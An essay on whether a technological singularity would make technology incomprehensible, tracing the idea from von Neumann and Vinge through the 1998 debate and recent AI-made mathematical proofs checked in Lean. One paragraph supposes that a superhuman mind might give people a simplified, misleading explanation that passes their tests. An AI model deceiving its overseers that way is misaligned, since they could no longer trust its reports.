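# Whether a Singularity Would Make Technology Like Magic, and Whether AI Can Transform Society Without One

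## What the words mean and what is being claimed

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which people create an intelligence greater than their own, after which technology advances far faster than before and becomes harder for humans to understand. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its usual form in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Some writers expect the event to produce technology that would look like magic to us, such as faster-than-light travel or molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of making products with machines that place atoms or molecules in planned positions. Others expect that, without a singularity, artificial intelligence (AI) will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The two groups often use the same words to mean different things.

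### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not settle towards any value, not even infinity.

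Ulam wrote nothing more about it. He did not say who chose the word, and he did not mention thinking machines. In a letter about the first draft, Ulam (1957) had also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the piece in haste. Von Neumann's published worry from those years was about running out of room on Earth. His *Can We Survive Technology?*, written two years before his death, argued that the industrial revolution had used up its safety margin, the new territory into which it had always been able to expand. The idea of runaway progress is older. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to thought itself and predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

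I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century.

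Good's definition implies that better machines would follow, but not how quickly. If each round of improvement is harder than the one before, progress can continue but slow down. Writers now mostly use "intelligence explosion" for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement comes sooner than the last. The claim that improvements come faster each time is an extra assumption.

Vinge first tied von Neumann's word to Good's machine in a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, which his own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". In the same passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared the transition to the knotted space-time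 at the centre of a black hole. The comparison blurs the event horizon, where light disappears from our view, with the singularity at the centre, where the known laws of science break down. The Long Now Foundation's account of the metaphor separates the two. Outsiders can't see in because of the horizon. Blurring the two probably started some of the later confusion over whether a technological singularity is a limit on our foresight or a break in the order of nature.

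Vinge was more careful about causes in his 1993 essay, which he first gave as a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. The cause he named was the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought could happen in four ways. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might, together with their users. People might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years away.

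He argued for speed by comparing humans with animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, because their adaptations are tested in the world itself. Humans can run the tests in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would be roughly as far ahead of us as we are of animals, and that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would likely arrive within the next century. He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running fast, while a strongly superhuman one differs in more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would add up to any human insight. What most writers now call superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance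 in virtually all domains, could in principle be of either kind.

Vinge knew he had changed von Neumann's meaning. He thought von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhumanity, he wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". People who expect transformation without a singularity predict something close to this glut, except that they expect society to absorb it.

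Vinge's wording about how well we can understand what lies beyond a singularity softened over the years. In 1993 he described science fiction writers facing "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, called what lies beyond only "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which is much easier to defend. He also explained that he picked the word because a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity breaks down, without anything having to become infinite, and in physics it is a place where the rules change profoundly. In what he called a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people may not even agree on when it began. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning.

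### Several claims under one word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) counts nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Some of them conflict, since some writers use the word for a runaway acceleration and others for the moment when acceleration ends. Sandberg adds that few if any people find the most literal meaning, infinite progress in finite time, plausible. Critics who dismiss the whole subject because physics doesn't allow infinities are therefore rejecting a view that almost nobody holds.

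He found three main groups among the nine and credited the observation to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1998 had divided Vinge's idea into claims that can be true or false independently. Bostrom called them verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability. Verticality means that progress becomes so fast that its curve looks nearly vertical. An ordinary exponential curve has no vertical part, because it doubles at fixed intervals and any stretch of it looks like any other once the axis is rescaled. Growth faster than exponential requires shrinking doubling times. Superintelligence means that minds far beyond ours come to exist, and unpredictability means that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards.

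Vinge seemed to Bostrom to believe all of this at once. If progress goes vertical and superintelligence arrives, but people turn out to have predicted the result rather well, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge misdescribed it. Bostrom thought this question was purely verbal but still worth settling, so that people stop misunderstanding each other. He was not at all sure that the result would be unpredictable, and he regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. It is a very strong claim, because it means that nobody can know anything about the later world. Someone who believes it has no reason to try to steer the event, since nobody could tell where any present action would lead.

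Sandberg had sorted the meanings differently in the 1990s, and the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported his three varieties. In the Transcension, humans become something completely different and unknowable, by augmenting themselves or by transferring their minds to computers. The Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is a date after which we can predict or understand little because events have become too strange. The Inflexion Point is the place on an S-shaped curve where growth is fastest and begins to slow. According to Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, used this last meaning in their own list of frequently asked questions. Sandberg's 2009 paper has an equation for it. If X is the amount of knowledge people have, K the total that can be known, and r a constant, then knowledge grows at the rate

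X′(t) = r(K − X)X.

While X is small, growth is nearly exponential. The rate peaks when people know half of what there is to know, then falls toward zero. A singularity of this kind is a historically short transition from having almost no technology to having all of it.

Broderick pointed out that a prediction horizon resembles a transcendence only because of our ignorance. It does not imply that anyone beyond the horizon will engineer space-time, create new universes or rewrite the laws of physics. A forecaster's inability to see past 2040 is no evidence about what physics permits in 2041. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version to believe in, because so many discussions of it end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as some religious discussions end with the will of God.

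### What Clarke meant by magic

The comparison with magic comes from the third law of Arthur C. Clarke, the British science fiction writer: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* traces it to a letter in *Science* of 19 January 1968, after which Clarke put it in a footnote to the 1973 revision of *Profiles of the Future*. Prucher (2009), in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)*, pointed out a possible earlier use in a lecture of May 1967. Clarke was half joking. His French publisher had promoted one of his remarks to a second law, so he added a third. Three had been enough for Newton, so he "modestly decided to stop there", according to the footnote, which is reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law* (2014).

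In Clarke's law, "indistinguishable" implies an observer who cannot tell technology from magic, so "magic" describes that person's knowledge as much as the machine. The idea long predates Clarke. University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* quotes the friar Roger Bacon, who remarked in the thirteenth century that the unlearned take many secrets of art and nature for magic. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), a nineteenth-century engineer passes for a wizard in the sixth century, which is funny because Twain's readers know how his tricks are done. The same confusion can arise when knowledge is lost. In several novels, people have forgotten where their own machines came from and sincerely believe they are casting spells.

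Clarke thought bafflement came in degrees. In *When Earthman and Alien Meet*, published the same month as his letter to *Science*, Clarke (1968) imagined the America of Lincoln's time picking up modern television. Much of it would make no sense to the viewers, but they would see that heavier-than-air machines can fly and would learn the principles of the design by simple observation. Neanderthals confronted by New York, however, might give up. Clarke also described civilizations that had been perfecting their technology for millions of years, and supposed that they would have done everything theoretically possible and worth doing. Yet he thought it highly probable that no material object can ever exceed the speed of light, so he put a physical limit on even his most advanced aliens. His third law concerns technology that an observer cannot explain, not technology that breaks physical law.

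### The claim as a chain

Transformative AI is a different kind of term because it defines AI by its effects. It means AI that brings about a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the systems are, whether they improve themselves, or whether anyone understands them. A collection of unintelligent, well-understood programs would qualify if it changed the economy enough. Superintelligence alone would not be enough, since its owners could keep it switched off. Fisher and Severini point out that the question of whether AI will transform society comes logically before the question of whether the transformation will be good or bad, and that public debate routinely skips to the second.

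The claim that a singularity would make technology like magic can now be written as four steps:

1. Superhuman minds come into existence.
2. They greatly speed up scientific and technical progress.
3. Progress continues until it reaches whatever physics allows.
4. Humans cannot understand the result.

Most of the excitement comes from combining the last two steps. People promise the wonders in step 3 and use step 4 as an excuse for not explaining how those wonders would work.

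Any link can fail without the others. In 1993 Vinge described how superhuman minds might never arrive: hardware becomes very powerful and then levels off because nobody manages to automate the design work, and people enjoy a golden age that is also an end of progress. In 2005 he proposed a formula for this outcome, in which software effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness, so every tenfold gain in hardware improves software by the same fixed amount. Superhuman minds might also exist but barely change the pace of technology, if most of the time goes to building and testing rather than thinking. Progress might become very fast but stop well short of the physical limits, or reach them and still not allow faster-than-light travel. And people might be able to follow the result. Vinge doubted they could, and compared our position to that of goldfish, but the first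 three links do not determine whether he was right.

The later steps also do not always need the earlier ones. Bostrom expected that molecular nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress by today's standards but no singularity, because the design problems would remain huge. SF Encyclopedia mentions the view that our networked present is already beyond anything past versions of our culture could have predicted, and that present did not require a superhuman mind.

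Whether AI needs a singularity to change society is a separate question from all four steps. Someone who doubts every step can still expect AI to remake the economy, and it is also consistent to accept them all but think that nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution will happen until there are superhuman minds.

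## Could people understand what a superhuman mind builds?

Vinge's case that people could not understand technology after a singularity rests largely on a comparison that More (2024) quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge imagined using a time machine to bring Mark Twain to 1997. He thought you could explain to Twain in a day or two how the world worked, and that Twain would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". In Vinge's view, progress so far has been the kind Twain could catch up with, but after a singularity we would understand as little as the goldfish.

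In a day or two, Twain could learn only the gist of modern technology. He would learn that aeroplanes carry people across oceans and that a box in the corner shows moving pictures from far away, but not how a transistor works, which most people alive today couldn't explain to him. If the gist counts as understanding, we might understand quite a lot of what a superhuman mind builds, for example that a machine removes carbon dioxide from the air. Twain would fail a stricter standard that required knowing the full workings, and so would nearly all of us with our own telephones. The goldfish fails by either standard. Vinge's argument works only if we would fail to grasp even the gist, which the goldfish comparison assumes.

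Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, draws a useful contrast between a mind that is only faster and one that is built differently. His example of a very fast dog illustrates how little speed may add by itself, though he allowed that a rewired dog might do better. If the fast mind is human, ordinary people could in principle have built whatever it builds, given more time. An explanation in human terms must therefore exist, although it may be very long. At a million times human speed, the rate in one of Vinge's examples, such a mind does a million years of thinking in a calendar year.

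Only a mind that differs from ours in more than speed could build something that humans could not explain at all. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like. He pictured minds that exchange thoughts far faster than speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. These traits are good reasons to doubt that we could know what it is like to be such a mind, but much weaker reasons to doubt that we could understand the machines it would make. Biologists, for example, understand bat sonar fairly well without knowing what it is like to be a bat.

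### A threshold, or one more rung

Most of the good objections date from 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians' email list.

Hanson's own comment challenged the goldfish comparison. He doubted that minds form a ladder on which each creature cannot understand anything much higher up. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restrictive ones. Goldfish cannot understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans gained this generality when they acquired general language, and Hanson thought that a mind with it could understand the general nature of other minds if it knew enough about minds.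 New kinds of mind might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that we could not learn them. People had already learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought.

A creature below a threshold can't see it, so there may be another one above us that we can't see. Eugene Leitl (1998) had raised this worry on the same list that July, in *Re: The Singularity*. Insects perceive and represent vastly more of the world than viroids (scraps of infectious RNA, simpler than viruses), and it seemed presumptuous to him to suppose that similar increases could not continue beyond humans.

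Damien Sullivan (1998) replied that this was no more presumptuous than supposing that no programming language will ever compute more than present ones can. He was referring to toy languages in Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In BlooP, every loop must have a limit on its repetitions before it starts, so the language can compute a great deal but not everything. FlooP has no such limit and can compute whatever any known computer can, given enough memory and time. Nobody has found a more powerful language, which would be called GlooP. The belief that none exists is a form of the Church–Turing thesis. Most computer scientists accept it, though nobody can prove it outright, because it links a mathematical definition to the informal idea of following a procedure.

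A universal Turing machine can imitate any other computer from a description of it, and a person with pencil and paper can do the same. Sullivan concluded that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." People who expect machines to think are already relying on Turing's account of computation, and Sullivan found it slightly incoherent for them to add that the machine will do something beyond that account. He didn't claim a proof. When Leitl brought up Clarke's line about magic, Sullivan answered that he didn't treat it as an axiom.

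His argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling on human understanding, but it doesn't rule one out, because a person can imitate a mind without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering Chinese messages, so well that people outside take the answers for a native speaker's. Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand anything. Someone who rejects that conclusion (maybe the room as a whole understands) can still agree that the person inside has learned no Chinese. Someone who worked through a superhuman program by hand would be in much the same position. At one step per second, they would also need about 32,000 years to do what a machine performing a trillion operations per second does in one second. Home computers of the 1970s understood nothing, even though they too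 were universal in Turing's sense, apart from their limited memory.

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, tried to close this gap in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In his view, people come to understand the world by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. He argues that this ability is universal, as computation is, so humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can. Other minds might have more speed and memory, but machines can give us more of both. If some things remained beyond us even then, he argues, we would have to regard part of the world as inexplicable, which he considers no better than appealing to the supernatural.

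The last step seems too quick. A goldfish can't understand thermodynamics, but that doesn't make refrigerators supernatural. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike goldfish, create explanations. Whether that answer works depends on whether there is only one kind of explaining. History gives him some support, since people worked out quantum mechanics with brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers. But history can't include ideas that nobody was able to have, and we wouldn't have noticed that we were missing them.

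Letting machines help also changes the question, because Vinge counted a close enough partnership of person and computer as superhuman. Anyone who needs that much help may already be on the far side of his singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar point to him in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", since he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to see quite clearly what was going on. Vinge retold the story in *Remembering Vernor Vinge: A 2008 Interview on the Technological Singularity* (Orban, 2024) and granted that his claim might be moot if people become smarter along the way, but it still matters for people who don't.

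### What Vinge gave up

Vinge told Kelly in *Singular Visionary* (1995) that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. He was used to people doubting that machines could ever equal humans, but in 1998 he found that the commentators mostly accepted that they could and attacked his claim of unknowability instead.

Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but he was prepared to defend a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the strong version, though a more level-headed view had come to seem increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He imagined a superhuman being whose conscious mind is no deeper than a person's, but which gets extraordinarily good intuitions from a huge amount of unconscious processing.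 We might get on with such a being quite easily. But it might be unable to say where its best ideas came from, as people often are, and so have trouble explaining its own inventions.

Hanson found the milder wording hard to object to and moved on to timing. Part of the reason is that the wording is loose. Quantum mechanics is arguably "qualitatively" less understandable than the steam engine, and humans developed it without a superhuman mind.

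Vinge repeated the mild version of his claim to the list on 16 September. Three days later, he used the goldfish comparison again to explain why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon". He wrote that the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with past technological horizons, but that the coming change was very likely to be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. In 2008 he still said he believed more strongly than most people that we can't see beyond the event. So he became more modest about what he could defend, but he was probably almost as convinced as before.

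### An air conditioner in the year 1000

Much of this disagreement comes from using "understand" for four different abilities: predicting an invention, inventing it, following an explanation of it, and checking that it works. A person can easily have one and lack another. Most people who use a lock could not have invented it but can follow a diagram of it, and a child can check that it holds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who also took part in the 1998 exchange, later developed the idea of cognitive uncontainability, which helps to separate these abilities. We can "contain" an agent if we can survey everything it might do. This is possible in noughts and crosses, where a patient person can work through every possible game, and no intelligence can beat a player who makes no mistakes. The real world offers far too many options to survey. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also defines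 a strong form, in which the agent knows facts that we don't and can use them to devise strategies that we would not recognise in advance as successful.

Someone in the Middle Ages would understand how running cool river water over surfaces in a house could cool it. The same person, shown a sketch of an air conditioner without a demonstration or explanation, would not recognize it as a way to cool anything. A related entry, *strong uncontainability*, lists knowledge this person lacks, including how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

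An air conditioner moves heat by pumping a fluid around a closed loop. It works because a liquid boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure. R-134a, a fluid long used in car air conditioners, boils at about 5 °C under three and a half times atmospheric pressure and at about 40 °C under ten times. On the low-pressure side, the fluid absorbs heat from the room as it boils. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, making it hotter than the air outdoors, so it releases heat there and turns back into liquid at about 40 °C. A narrow valve lowers the pressure, the liquid becomes cold again, and the cycle repeats. This moves heat from a room at 25 °C to a street at 32 °C, the opposite of the direction it would flow on its own.

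Suppose we are about to give the plans to a skilled metalworker in the year 1000, and we first ask him how people will cool their houses a thousand years later. He would probably suggest thicker walls, more shade, or channels of river water. He would be right that people will want cool houses, but wrong about nearly everything else. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) argued that partial foresight like this can still be useful. His example was butterflies, which know nothing about human society but treat people as large animals to avoid, and are right often enough for this to help them. Lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from us. Finney expected that we might predict superhuman minds in the same rough way. Such predictions would still miss a lot, just as a butterfly that sees people only as large animals can't anticipate insecticide.

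The metalworker could not have invented the machine without knowing the law relating pressure to temperature. He would also have needed a suitable fluid, seals that hold it at ten atmospheres, and a steady source of power. Even if he had drawn the exact plans by accident, he would have had no reason to build from them, because they would have looked to him like an elaborate way to move a liquid in a circle.

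He could follow an explanation, though. If he worked a hand pump, he would feel it grow warm as it compressed the air. He already knows that wet skin feels cold in the wind, so a teacher could use that to explain that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates. Boiling water on a mountain would show him that it boils at a lower temperature where the air is thinner. Electricity would take longer to explain, but the compressor could run on a water wheel, which he already knows about.

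This puts the metalworker in Twain's position, not the goldfish's. By Yudkowsky's definition, the strategy baffles us only until someone supplies the missing background facts. The air conditioner is therefore strong evidence that a superhuman mind could surprise us, and could even show us its plans without our seeing why they would work, but it isn't evidence that we couldn't follow the explanation. An example of that would have to depend on background facts that nobody could teach us, so a device that a human understood well enough to use as the example wouldn't qualify.

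Checking that the machine works is easier still. Before any lessons, the metalworker can switch it on and hold a hand in front of the vent. But this shows only that the machine cools the room, not that it does nothing else. Testing for a stated goal can be very easy, while testing for unwanted effects requires some idea of where to look. Around 1930, engineers began replacing the poisonous gases in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed far safer. The engineers understood their machines well, but it was not until 1974 that two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

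In his replies to commentators, Vinge recalled suggesting that, after a singularity, any goal that humans can state and objectively measure might be attainable. He agreed with the physicist Michael Nielsen, however, that some clear goals are unattainable. People in such a world could state a goal and measure whether they had achieved it without needing to predict, invent or understand the means of achieving it. They would also get any unwanted results they had forgotten to rule out.

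### Explanations too long to use

Sullivan and Deutsch both make an exception for limits of memory and time, and in practice the exception could cover more cases than the rule. Sullivan thought that people could understand a superintelligence in principle, and eventually in detail, but that the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time they reached it. He compared this to using an Intel 8086, a processor from 1978, to break codes made by a processor many generations newer that changes its keys every day.

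An explanation can also be too long for anyone to read. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 44 million words a year, or a little over two billion in fifty years. If the shortest full explanation of some device ran to ten billion words, no one could finish it, even if every sentence were in plain English. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person could easily produce an explanation of that length.

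People might understand a design too complex for any one of them by dividing the work. Hanson pointed out that groups already understand things that no one person does, and Sullivan mentioned having heard that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, though people build and repair it. They can do this because each part of the aircraft can be understood mostly on its own. The people who work on the landing gear need to know the aircraft's weight and where the gear attaches, but not how the engines burn fuel. Human designers have to keep the connections between parts simple because their memories are small. A designer with an enormous memory would not have to, and might let every part depend on every other if that saved some weight. Even a thousand people could not divide up the work of understanding such a design, because no part would make sense without the rest.

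A good theory can make an explanation much shorter, as the law of pressure and temperature does for the metalworker, but a short explanation may not exist. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ binary descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten digits, however clever the person looking for it. Useful machines aren't random and usually contain plenty of pattern, but the best design for some purpose may still be one that nobody can summarise. Deutsch could reply that a mass of detail without a pattern isn't an explanation, and that a superhuman mind would have no explanation of it either. That seems right, but it wouldn't help people decide whether to switch the machine on.

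People can sometimes check a result even when they have no hope of understanding an explanation of it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 54,173,879 is tedious by hand, but anyone given the answer, 7,919 and 6,841, can multiply them to confirm it in a minute. The person checking doesn't need to know how the answer was found, as is already the case with AI-made proofs in mathematics. Most machines, however, can't be checked this simply.

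The metalworker also had a patient teacher who told him the truth. A superhuman mind might not bother to teach us, or it might give us a simplified explanation that satisfies us but leaves out something important. We could test that explanation as we test any other theory, by checking its predictions, but a false explanation would pass if its predictions were right in every case we thought to try.

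## What AI-made proofs and designs show about human understanding

Until recently, arguments about whether people could understand the work of a superhuman mind had to rely on analogies to goldfish and medieval metalworkers. AI systems now produce proofs and designs that no human had produced, so we can examine who checked and explained each one, and how long that took. None of these systems is superhuman in Vinge's strong sense, but their results show that predicting, inventing, following and checking are separate abilities. In mathematics, the gap between following a proof and checking it has become a practical problem.

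### A counterexample that fits on three lines

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, was false. Monash Lens used his whole message as the title of its article, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable, and he credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

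The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, you can undo the map locally, which means that you can recover the input from the output as long as you already know roughly where the input was. The conjecture was that you could then do without the hint. Fable's map takes three complex numbers x, y and z to

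(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it is impossible to tell from that output alone which of the three was the input.

A patient student could confirm this counterexample by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its computer-checked confirmation to the day the counterexample was announced. Finding the map was harder. For a map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, and there are far fewer coefficients to adjust to make that happen. The mathematician Terence Tao made this count in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog What's new, and thought a brute-force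 search was highly unlikely to succeed.

Tao's post appeared one day after the announcement. Others had already explained the example geometrically, and he wanted an explanation with as few unexplained coincidences as possible. He started with school algebra, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, A, B and C, so it arises in three ways, as A times BC, B times AC, or C times AB. Multiplication is therefore three-to-one, which is why Fable's map sends three points to the same point. The multiplication can still be undone locally if the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic, because a small change in the product moves each root only slightly and you can still tell which root belongs to which factor.

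The pairs of polynomials do not yet form an ordinary three-dimensional space, as the conjecture requires. Tao fixed one coefficient of the cubic, which left a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He could verify this by calculation, but he wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, took a different approach and could explain which terms appear in the map but not their coefficients. Tao's calculation does produce those coefficients, up to trivial changes of variable.

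Everyone could check the counterexample immediately, and within a day experts could explain nearly all of it. It is like the air conditioner in the year 1000, because people had not been able to find it but could explain it with ideas they already knew. Tao did have some help from AI, since he discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

### How a program certifies a proof that nobody has read

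Most proofs are long, and a long proof can hide a mistake, but a program called a proof checker can check it without understanding what it is about. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the mathematician David Hilbert's definition, now about a century old, of a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last statement is the theorem. The program only has to compare each line with the axioms and earlier lines, much as an auditor can confirm that a company's figures add up without knowing how to make its products.

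Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the proof checker that mathematicians use most. Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. Writing formal proofs used to take a lot of labour. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines in earlier checkers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

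A checker can only certify the statement someone gives it. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard shows how easily someone can get that statement wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way of writing it in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the result. A mistake that made a hard statement trivially true would be dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

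Buzzard therefore asks four questions of any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the one in ordinary mathematical language? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and no other? Does it exploit a bug in Lean itself? Lean has had at least one serious bug. Answering the first question still takes a person who understands the subject, and sometimes nobody has done the checking. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought that by far the best evidence that the definitions were correct was that the theorem had turned out to be provable.

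A machine-checked proof gives very strong certainty, but that certainty covers less than people may suppose. Of 290 results with Lean code that OpenAI released that October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. A readable paper can also describe a different argument from the one the machine checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, so someone who read only the paper on that result would not have seen the argument that was checked.

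### A month with the Unique Games proof

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results in OpenAI's October release and found complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of them. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and his colleagues considered this normal for mathematics at the frontier.

The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic that wraps around at some large prime number p, as a clock does at 12. Khot conjectured that when some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies even 1 percent is NP-hard. This means an efficient method for finding one would also efficiently solve a huge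 class of problems that computer scientists believe can't be solved efficiently. The conjecture implies many limits on approximate solutions to practical problems.

Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem since about 2009, read the proof the night it came out. She wrote to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", with a lot of name-dropping and much that made no sense. Aaronson (2026) quoted this first reaction in *The Mathocalypse* and added that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the released proofs yet, though this one had a Lean certificate.

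She then spent nearly all her time on it for several weeks. She worked with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other specialists, and with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October she had given two talks on the proof, and on 4 November, 29 days after the release, she gave a three-hour public lecture.

By then Moshkovitz could identify the proof's new idea, an error-correcting code that the AI had constructed and that she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". Proofs in this area use such codes to write a message with so much redundancy that a reader can test it by looking in just a few places. Earlier attempts had relied on the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and the limitations of each had blocked progress. Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) says that her lecture explains the new code and how it gets around the old obstacles, but does not reach the soundness analysis,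 which shows that the test cannot be fooled. Aaronson judged that she probably understood the proof as well as anyone, and other experts were still writing more readable versions.

A month is not long for a problem that had resisted people for 24 years, but several of the world's leading experts needed that long, even though they already knew why every earlier approach had failed and had an AI to question. Bad writing was also part of the difficulty. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed a remark that someone had asked Claude for a better written version of the proof and received one, and wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

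Mathematicians understood other proofs sooner. The October release also included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported 13 days later that human experts had worked out how the proof works. Mathematicians had expected to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". By the time a startup announced an AI-assisted proof of a quantum computing conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis in early November, four other researchers had already written a clear exposition of it.

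### Certified in a day

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis after months of work with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to x never differs from a certain smooth estimate by more than a constant times √x log x. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper.

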